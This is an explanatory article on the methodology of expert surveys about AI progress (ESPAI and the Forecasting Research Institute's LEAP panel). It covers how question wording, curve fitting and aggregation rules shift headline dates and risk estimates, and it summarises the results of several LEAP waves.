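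Bouchard, whose critique appeared four days after the LEAP report, used a volcano to show that a forecast of how many experts will say something has happened is different from the probability that it will happen. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so the sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption 51% likely might answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely might answer 0%, so neither answer gives the person's probability of an eruption. Bouchard also compared the LEAP figures to a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, which does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

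Connacher Murphy, the LEAP report's first author, replied that the institute had asked about the panel's votes so that it could check the answers and reward accurate ones. Murphy still defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the report described each one as the probability that a scenario would be the best match. Bouchard and another critic kept objecting, and by December 2 the institute had changed the text. The corrected version states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario.

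The new wording accurately describes what the institute asked, but some respondents may not have understood the question that way. It was easy to misread, as the institute's own first report showed, and they may have given their personal probability of each scenario instead of a share of votes. Nobody can now tell how many did, so even with the corrected label, the 23% figure is a poor guide to how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

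Bouchard also objected that the scenarios included no option for near-stagnation. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that calling this much progress "slow" could push respondents toward higher expectations. Murphy answered that "best matching" covered anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that the answers did not suggest a strong effect. But as Bouchard pointed out, answers to one version of a question cannot show how people would have answered another. ESPAI's designers could measure the difference between asking about "tasks" and asking about "occupations" only because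 they used both wordings.

### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect in this field concerns the probability of human extinction. During its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public online. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). At first, the median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. These looked reasonable beside the tournament's results. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the tournament, gives median estimates for extinction from any cause of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

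The institute then went back to the same people with a list of eight or ten events of known probability, such as death by lightning, and asked for the risk as a 1-in-X chance. The medians fell dramatically:

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

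These people had received no new information about extinction. The format and the list of examples had both changed, although the result is often described as an effect of odds versus percentages alone. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that the risk was tiny.

Percentages have a similar problem. Someone who means "very unlikely" will often write 1% or 2%, because anything below 1% requires decimals, which most people rarely use. Karger described an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan wanted to be optimistic and suggested about 15%.

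Odds are not always better than percentages. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies such as "5 in every 1,000" over percentages for probabilities below 1%, but warns against comparing chances written as "1 in X", because some readers think a 1-in-700 chance is greater than a 1-in-500 chance, since 700 is the larger number. This advice is about reading probabilities, but someone who misreads odds could also make a mistake when giving their own.

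It is unclear how much of this applies to experts, because by September 2024 the institute had not repeated the experiment with specialists or superforecasters. Their answers may change less, since many had considered the risks before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that an effect a thousandth as large would still reduce a 6% risk to about 1 in 12,500. ESPAI's respondents also estimated the chance of extremely bad outcomes in percentages, and even these estimates varied with the wording. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

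Researchers can test question formats on rare events whose true frequency they know. Karger gave the example of asking how likely a person is to be killed by lightning or a falling refrigerator. The institute had begun such an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, and the first few hundred participants were more accurate in some formats than in others. Even if one format clearly did best, there would still be some doubt about its accuracy for extinction, which has no past frequency to compare with.

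Some forecasts are less sensitive to how the question is asked. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, researchers asked people to predict the findings of three studies in development economics. They randomly varied the reference values, the units, the range of the slider and whether people used a slider or typed a number. The forecasts generally changed little. People may have had firmer views to report because the outcome of a planned study is much easier to picture than full automation or extinction. If that is the reason, wording will matter most for the distant and unfamiliar events that AI surveys ask about.

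### What to check in a headline date

To interpret the headline "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047", a reader first needs to know which event the survey asked about, because the same survey gives 2116 if "human-level" means that machines could do every occupation. The reader then needs to know what instructions respondents received and which questions came before this one.

The forecast date may be decades earlier when experts are asked only for years than when they are asked only for probabilities, even if the two groups agree. A reported percentage may be the chance of an event or a prediction of how other people will vote, and the original question will show which. For very small risks, it also helps to check what examples, if any, respondents saw first.

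Adamczewski advises against reducing a forecast to its 50% date and suggests giving two points on the curve instead. For the 2023 HLMI forecast, those would be a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110.

Changes between rounds of the same survey are usually more trustworthy than the forecast dates themselves, because any bias from the wording will probably affect both rounds similarly. This does not apply to comparisons between different surveys. A gap of ten or fifteen years between two surveys' dates is smaller than the gap ESPAI produced among its own respondents by changing the answer format.

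## Combining many answers into one forecast

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from 1,714 people who each gave three year-and-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves to get one date. Some other reasonable ways of fitting or averaging the curves would have moved the published dates by decades.

### From three answers to a curve

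The engineer from the earlier example gave hotel-cleaning robots a 10% chance by the end of 2029, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2060. Those dates are 3, 10 and 34 years from the end of 2026.

The engineer's answers leave open what the engineer thinks about 2045. AI Impacts uses two answer formats, fixed years and fixed probabilities, and can combine them only by filling such gaps to turn every answer into a full curve. Comparing survey rounds raises the same problem, since "ten years from now" was 2032 in one round and 2033 in the next.

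For the curve, Grace and colleagues chose the gamma distribution, a standard model for waiting times. It starts at zero and has a long tail of late dates. The probability density at *t* years is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

The scale, θ, stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis. The shape, k, determines how the early, middle and late dates are spaced relative to each other.

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly, but generally not three. Stretching the curve doesn't change the ratios between its dates, so k alone has to produce both of the engineer's ratios, and no value of k does. The engineer's 10% date is 0.3 times as far away as the 50% date, and the 90% date is 3.4 times as far away. A gamma curve with k = 2 has ratios of 0.32 and 2.3, which is close for the 10% date but too low for the 90% date. With k = 1, the ratios are 0.15 and 3.3,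 so only the 90% date fits well.

### Scoring a miss

Since the curve has to miss somewhere, the analyst needs a rule for deciding which misses are worst. Such a rule is called a loss function, and the best curve is the one with the lowest total loss. If p is the respondent's probability at each of the three points and q is the curve's, the two main candidates are:

squared error = Σ (p − q)²

log loss = −Σ [p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

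The two rules can disagree about which curve is better. Here are two gamma curves for the engineer, both passing exactly through the middle answer:

| | Engineer's answer | Curve with k = 1 | Curve with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 3 years | 10% | 19% | 9% |
| Chance within 10 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance within 34 years | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Squared error | | 0.0077 | 0.0061 |
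| Log loss | | 1.37 | 1.42 |

Squared error is lower for k = 2, because a miss of eight percentage points at the late end adds slightly less error than a miss of nine points at the early end. Log loss is lower for k = 1, because it penalizes the late miss more heavily. Moving from 90% to 98% cuts the chance of still having no such robot after 34 years from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 45, which is a big change in what the engineer believes.

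Grace and colleagues fitted their curves using squared error. Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 data in December 2024, thinks this was a mistake and gives the example of a respondent who put the chance of a milestone at 90% within 150 years. The fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Squared error counts this as a miss of about 0.1, no worse than fitting 60% to someone who answered 50%. Under log loss, the first miss adds more than 25 times as much to the total as the second.

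When a gamma curve could not match all three answers, minimizing squared error tended to fit two of them closely and the third very poorly. In the worst cases Adamczewski examined, the poorly fitted answer was always the 10% or 90% one. By an informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

Yet the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski tried to correct the poor fits, first with log loss, then with other standard families of curves, and finally with "flexible" curves that pass through all three answers exactly. This is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, although Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the bad ones matter so little. The poor fits would be a serious problem for anyone studying individual respondents, but they do not undermine the published dates.

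### Averaging across probabilities or across years

Once every respondent has a curve, the analyst still has to choose whether to average the probabilities for each year or the dates for each probability. Suppose one person gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2050, while another gives it 30% by 2050 and 50% by 2080. Averaging their probabilities for 2050 gives a 60% chance by that year. Averaging the dates at which they reach 50% gives a combined curve that doesn't reach 50% until 2060.

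The published ESPAI curves average respondents' probabilities. Averaging their years instead fails on real answers because the number of years has a lower limit but no upper limit. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000.

The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines the probabilities or the dates. If at least half of the respondents give HLMI a 30% chance or more by 2040, then at least half of them reach 30% in 2040 or earlier. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for this convenience.

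The mean and median differ most when opinion is lopsided. If five people put the chance of an event at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. The survey answers are often lopsided in this way. For example, the answers about the chance of FAOL within 50 years had a median of 10% and a mean of about 25%.

For all six milestones that Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. This is because a minority who expect rapid progress pull the mean up in the early years, while a minority who doubt that the milestone will ever be reached hold it down in the later years. The median curve is therefore steeper than the mean curve and suggests more confidence about the timing.

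For FAOL, the probabilities respondents give for dates around 2080 to 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. This makes the median fragile, since a few people moving from one cluster to the other could shift it a long way. The median also reflects little of the smaller cluster. Someone preparing for an early arrival would do better with the mean. If a tenth of respondents are certain of the event and everyone else rules it out, the mean is 10% while the median is zero.

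### How much weight extreme answers deserve

The ordinary mean handles small probabilities poorly because it hardly distinguishes between "unlikely" and "almost impossible". Some forecasting researchers recommend the geometric mean of odds instead. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds, takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of forecasts, and converts the result back into a probability.

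For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the odds are 1/99 and 1/9. Their product is about 0.00112, the square root is 0.0335, and the corresponding probability is 3.2%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead of 1%, the results are:

| Rule | 1% and 10% | 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of odds | About 3.2% | About 1.0% |

When the first forecaster becomes ten times as doubtful, the mean drops by less than half a percentage point, while the geometric mean of odds falls by two thirds. The median of two numbers is always their mean, so the median and mean can differ only in larger groups.

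The bigger response is right if the forecaster can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-100 chance, for example because their many past forecasts of rare events proved accurate. If "0.1%" just means "very unlikely", the bigger response wrongly gives the most influence to the person who expresses the most confidence, whether or not they know more. ESPAI respondents mostly fit the second case, because they have no track record on events of this kind and the experiments with percentages and odds showed how loosely people use very small numbers.

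The rule also fails on the ESPAI data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the whole product zero, and a 0% combined with a 100% leaves the result undefined. Computers can also store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but round 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1, so extreme confidence that something will happen distorts the result more than equally extreme doubt.

An analyst can avoid zeros by setting limits, a technique called winsorizing. A 1% floor, for instance, raises every lower answer to 1%. But the result then depends heavily on the floor chosen. In the example above, a 1% floor raises the 0.1% answer back to 1% and the combined forecast from 1.0% back to 3.2%. Adamczewski therefore rejected the method for headline results, but used it to see how heavily the ordinary mean discounts extreme views. On the ESPAI data, the mean gives roughly the same curve as the geometric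 mean of odds with limits at 10% and 90%. Those limits are severe because the survey asks half its respondents for the dates at which they think the probability will reach 10% and 90%.

### The 2023 data, reanalyzed

Adamczewski's preferred forecast combines the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), uses flexible curves and takes the median. The first two rows below use the original method:

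| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL date of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's own calculation, and Grace and colleagues published 2116 for the same point.

Most of the change comes from mixing in the FAOL answers and from Adamczewski's choice to give the two questions equal weight. The FAOL answers move the early part of the HLMI curve later, and the equal weighting moves it further. About 69% of the answers were about HLMI, so simply pooling all the answers would have kept the result closer to the HLMI dates.

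The effect of the median is clearest at the late end. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the original curves. Averaging those curves could not give this result, because both are still below 80% in 2103. The respondents' answers are the same, so the greater certainty comes from switching to the median.

By contrast, the type of curve and the loss function made almost no difference. Adamczewski feels confident that switching to flexible curves is an improvement, but it has a minimal effect on the numbers. Switching to the median has a large effect, but Adamczewski's confidence that it is an improvement is "very low".

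The 2103 date shows how much the late part of the forecast depends on a choice that the data cannot settle, so it should not replace 2110 or 2843 as a better estimate. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that the code is public, so anyone can try a different rule.

The reanalysis also improved how the forecast is displayed. The original charts showed a narrow confidence interval around the mean and a few randomly chosen individual curves. Adamczewski instead shaded the range covering the middle half of respondents. That band runs from 1% to 60% for 2048, where the combined forecast is 20%, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. A band covering 95% of respondents would have filled almost the entire chart.

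### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

On many LEAP questions each expert gives a range, which makes it possible to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement.

Panelists usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile for some quantity, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three numbers. They use a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on only one side, such as dollars invested, and a beta distribution for those with limits on both sides, such as percentages. Both distributions have only two parameters, so the curve may not match all three numbers exactly. They choose the curve that minimizes squared errors in the quantity itself, whereas Grace and colleagues minimized squared errors in probability.

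LEAP pools its experts' curves by averaging their probabilities at every value, the same method used for the published ESPAI curves. The result is a mixture distribution, which is equivalent to picking an expert at random and then drawing an outcome from that expert's curve. LEAP's headline figures are calculated differently and are usually the median of the experts' 50th percentiles.

As before, the total variance is the average of the experts' own variances (individual uncertainty) plus the variance of their mean forecasts (disagreement).

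Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. Their variances are 25 and 225, so individual uncertainty contributes the average, 125. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so disagreement contributes 10², or 100. The total variance is 225, of which 56% comes from individual uncertainty and 44% from disagreement.

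The actual split for this question was similar, at 53% and 47%. The middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6% of work hours. This is wider than the range between the experts' median 25th and 75th percentiles, 9% to 28%, because the pooled range includes disagreement between experts as well as each expert's own uncertainty.

The proportion of variance that comes from disagreement depends on the subject and the year being forecast. For work hours, it rose from 35% in forecasts for 2025 to 47% in forecasts for 2030. For the share of new-drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement fell from 59% of the variance in forecasts for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

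These shares are uncertain because variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, and the LEAP experts gave no estimates below their 25th percentile or above their 75th. Those tails come from the fitted curves, so a different family of curves could change the shares.

A pooled distribution also may not be the most accurate forecast a group can produce, as Murphy and colleagues point out. Suppose two forecasters have seen different evidence for rain and each puts the chance at 70%. Someone who had seen all the evidence might say 85%, but the average is still 70%. Pooling can therefore make a group look less certain than its combined knowledge justifies. Methods that correct for this remove the disagreement between forecasters, so they cannot be used to measure it.

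### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, extended the split to four parts to test Tom Cunningham's claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Economists and other groups forecast several US economic measures, first with no conditions and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated how likely rapid progress was.

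The researchers could use these answers to work out what each person expected if progress was slow or moderate. For example, an economist might expect growth of 2.5% overall and 4.3% with rapid progress, and give rapid progress a 10% chance. Their forecast for slow or moderate progress must then be 2.3%, because 0.1 × 4.3 + 0.9 × 2.3 = 2.5.

The same calculation for variances sometimes gave an impossible negative number. This happens when someone's overall range is too narrow to be consistent with the probability and range they gave for rapid progress. The researchers removed these cases, which made up more than a tenth of the economists' answers on some questions.

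They then split the variance by scenario, and split each part again by person. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the result was:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

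Individual uncertainty makes up about 84% of the total, compared with 49% across LEAP's first three waves. One plausible reason is that GDP growth has a long, fairly stable record that gives economists a common starting point, while many of LEAP's questions are about things that barely existed a few years ago. Disagreement matters more for some distant outcomes, such as the 2050 labor force participation rate, where it accounts for about 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts.

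The relevant comparison for Cunningham's claim is between disagreement about AI's economic effects (16.1%) and disagreement about how likely each scenario is (0.3%). Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what advanced AI would do to the economy. The 0.3% figure is so small partly because the scenarios change the growth forecasts little. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a chance of between about 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from one end of that range to the other changes expected growth by only 0.13 points.

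Each scenario also covers research, coding, robotics and more, so two economists who imagine "rapid" progress may have different AI capabilities in mind. The calculation would then count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is limited, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

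Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides more disagreement about AI. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of anywhere from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 points, so separating them would probably not overturn the result for 2030.

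## Repeated expert panels and how groups of forecasters differ

Splitting the variance of a forecast shows how much experts disagree at one time, but finding out whether they change their minds requires asking the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP partly to track such changes. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions in the same weeks, so differences in wording or timing can't explain gaps between the groups.

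### Who is on the panel

The ESPAI team invites people who have published at certain conferences. LEAP's designers wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, and Murphy and colleagues describe drawing up lists in four fields. They chose computer scientists who were among the most-cited AI authors or had written top-rated papers at leading conferences. They found economists through much-cited work on AI, a standing panel of US economic experts and the attendance lists of conferences on the economics of AI. The industry list consisted of contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded AI companies, and the policy list of researchers at think tanks and institutes. They also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI, and invitees could recommend colleagues.

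The lists grew to 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Most of the other experts on the panel probably joined on a colleague's recommendation. From the industry list, 57 of 1,640 people took part, compared with 96 of 881 from the policy list. ESPAI's response rate in 2023 was twice LEAP's 7%, but its respondents filled in a single questionnaire that took about 15 minutes, while LEAP asks its panelists for 30 to 40 minutes every month.

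With so many refusals, the panel could easily be lopsided, so the team compared the people who answered the first wave with the people it had set out to reach:

| | Target group | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Work at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Have ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |

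Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. The institute's criteria for ties to the movement included working on AI safety or catastrophic risks. People with such ties were twice as common among respondents as in the target group, while employees of leading labs were less than half as common.

The team corrected for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Analysts adjust the weights until the sample matches the target on one characteristic, then the next, and repeat the cycle until all of them approximately match. In the results, a lab employee has a weight of about two and someone with ties to effective altruism has a weight of less than half.

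Murphy and colleagues report that weighting did not meaningfully change the results. This is reassuring, but the check is not very sensitive. Weighting reduced the share of people with ties to effective altruism by 16 percentage points. Even if those people rated an event 20 points more likely than everyone else did, the average would fall by only about three points (0.16 × 20). Weighting also can't correct the results if, say, the lab employees who declined hold different views from the ones who joined.

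The superforecasters came through Good Judgment, a company that maintains a pool of them, and 60 of the 67 invited took part. For the public sample, the institute first approached about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier projects. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population. LEAP's public sample is therefore more used to forecasting than respondents to an ordinary opinion poll.

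### Written reasons and repeated answers

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. The explanations from the first three waves total 1.7 million words, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Human and AI judges score the explanations, and the best ones win prizes. The institute keeps the scoring criteria secret so that panelists can't tailor their explanations to them.

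The experts' explanations show why they disagree. One wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid AI progress in the next five. Another called the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems. Both were looking at the same record, so a little more evidence of the same kind might not resolve their disagreement.

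A third expert argued that when AI speeds up most of an economy, the steps it cannot speed up become more costly, as a bottleneck in the Suez Canal costs more when world shipping grows. Someone who reasons this way can expect both very capable AI and modest economic effects, a combination that is hard to infer from the numbers alone.

The institute can track how panelists change their minds, score their forecasts on questions that resolve early, and check whether the more accurate panelists hold different views about the distant future. A one-off survey can also include short-range questions, but researchers must stay in contact with respondents to give them feedback and see how they adjust.

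Panelists can read the results of earlier waves and compare themselves with the group, which makes convergence harder to interpret. If their forecasts converge over three years, they may have learned from the evidence or simply moved toward each other. ESPAI draws a new sample each time, so its respondents have had much less exposure to the group's earlier answers.

### The first three waves

In the second half of 2025, the panel forecast AI's abilities, its use in science and its spread through society. The median expert expected large increases by 2030:

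| | Latest figure at the time | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| US electricity used to train and run AI | 1% | 7% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | 0.27% | 20% |
| Yearly private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion |

For 2040, the median forecasts were 12% for electricity and 30% for companionship. Companionship here includes emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships. Seven percent of US electricity is about one and a half times what all US data centers were using. Even the quarter of experts with the lowest forecasts gave medians of up to 5% for AI alone.

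Murphy and colleagues describe the 18% forecast for work hours as more than a fourfold rise, but the survey showed respondents a starting level of 2%, from an early draft of a study that later revised its estimate. The experts were therefore forecasting a ninefold rise from the level they were shown. They might well have answered higher if they had seen the revised figure.

The median expert also expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The institute did not ask how much of the difference AI would cause.

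### What had changed by Wave 8

In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. It asks where AI will stand in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("century"), agriculture at 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans at 10 ("epoch").

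Each panelist spreads 100% across the levels, which gives an expected level. Someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8, for example, has an expected level of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who had completed both waves:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

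A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% changed it by one level or less. Two separate surveys would have shown only the small net rise, which could have come from a different mix of respondents.

The level people thought most likely changed more clearly. The share of these experts who chose "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century." The superforecasters' average is now 0.17 levels below the experts', compared with 0.36 before, while the gap between experts and the public has widened slightly.

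These changes describe only the people who stayed on the panel. Those who left may have changed their views in other ways, or may have left because the subject no longer interested them.

Wave 8 also included questions about METR's time horizon. The leading horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030. The corresponding answers were 3.5 hours and 2028 for superforecasters, and 3 hours and 2037 for the public.

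The experts' two median answers are hard to reconcile, because they imply that the horizon will more than double in about eight months and then take up to four years to grow by a similar factor. The two medians can come from different people, but many experts must have expected a sharp slowdown, doubted that METR would keep up with longer tasks, or answered each question without considering the other. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

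### Why "AGI by 2050" is conditional

The institute's heading for Wave 8 gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, but the question had two steps. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and then said when this would happen if it did.

The median expert gave an 80% chance in the first step. In the second, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 0.8 gives the overall chance:

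| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's forecast for 2050 is therefore about 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts the even chance at about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80% in the first step, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall forecast is about 40% by 2047.

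Even the 40% is an approximation, because it multiplies two medians that may belong to different people. Three invented experts show how far off this can be:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Expert B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Expert C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the median expert in this group gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2050. Multiplying medians can also produce a figure that is too low. The institute could avoid both errors by multiplying each person's own answers before taking the median.

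The forecast also concerns a vote. The scenario question in Wave 1 asked what share of panelists would choose an answer, but this one asks for the chance that a majority will agree, so the answers are probabilities of agreement. If skeptics on the panel are slow to concede, the vote could come years after the first system that meets the definition.

### Risks and benefits in Waves 9 and 10

Besides repeating some questions, the Forecasting Research Institute gives each wave a new theme. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, describes Wave 4, which covered AI's effect on AI research. Waves 9 and 10 ran between May and July 2026 and covered AI's dangers and benefits. Wave 10 appears to be the latest with published results.

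In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts see an even chance that it comes by 2035, which makes the overall chance by then about 31%.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is true for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 forecasts are 0.08% and 1%, a ratio of about twelve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave 0.3% by 2030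 and 2% by 2050 when no pace of progress was assumed. Percentages this small depend heavily on how people use numbers near zero.

Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because both models had already been released.

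For Wave 10, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* again compares slow and rapid progress. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Forecasts of global life satisfaction, however, hardly varied with the pace of AI progress. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had also changed it little.

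### Experts, superforecasters and the public

LEAP's experts generally expect faster progress than the public. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from the first three waves. The public expected less progress in 71% of them and more in 21%. In the rest, the groups were statistically indistinguishable. These forecasts come from only 14 questions, each with several dates or percentiles, so they are not independent.

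The typical difference is also modest. Murphy and colleagues express it as a 16% advantage over chance, which means that in a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one member of the public, the expert predicts faster progress about 58% of the time and the member of the public does about 42% of the time, ignoring ties.

On some questions the two groups expect different trajectories. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up a larger share of new-drug sales in 2027 than the experts did, but a smaller share in 2040 (15%, compared with the experts' 25%). The public seems to think that AI has already achieved more in medicine than the experts do, and that its progress will speed up less.

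Superforecasters' predictions were at first close to the experts' but tended to be more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute found no detectable difference in 69% of forecasts. Where the groups did differ, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, they predicted that autonomous vehicles would make 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts predicted 20%. Drug discovery was the exception, where superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of new-drug sales in 2040. By Wave 8, superforecasters were no longer more cautious on several headline questions, and they gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks.

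Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons between pairs of these groups across 68 forecasts, 32 showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the popular idea that economists are more skeptical about AI than enthusiastic AI company staff. However, each group had only 68 to 119 people, so moderate differences could have gone undetected.

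The groups differ more on whether AI's effects will be good. In Wave 8, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts thought AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Most experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, while slightly more of the public expected it to make people worse at them than better. But about two thirds of experts and a similar share of the public expected people to become worse at forming close relationships.

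### When AI will match the superforecasters

In Wave 5, the institute asked when an AI system would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test comparing the accuracy of AI systems' forecasts with superforecasters' results from 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. A February 2026 post summarizing the results called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

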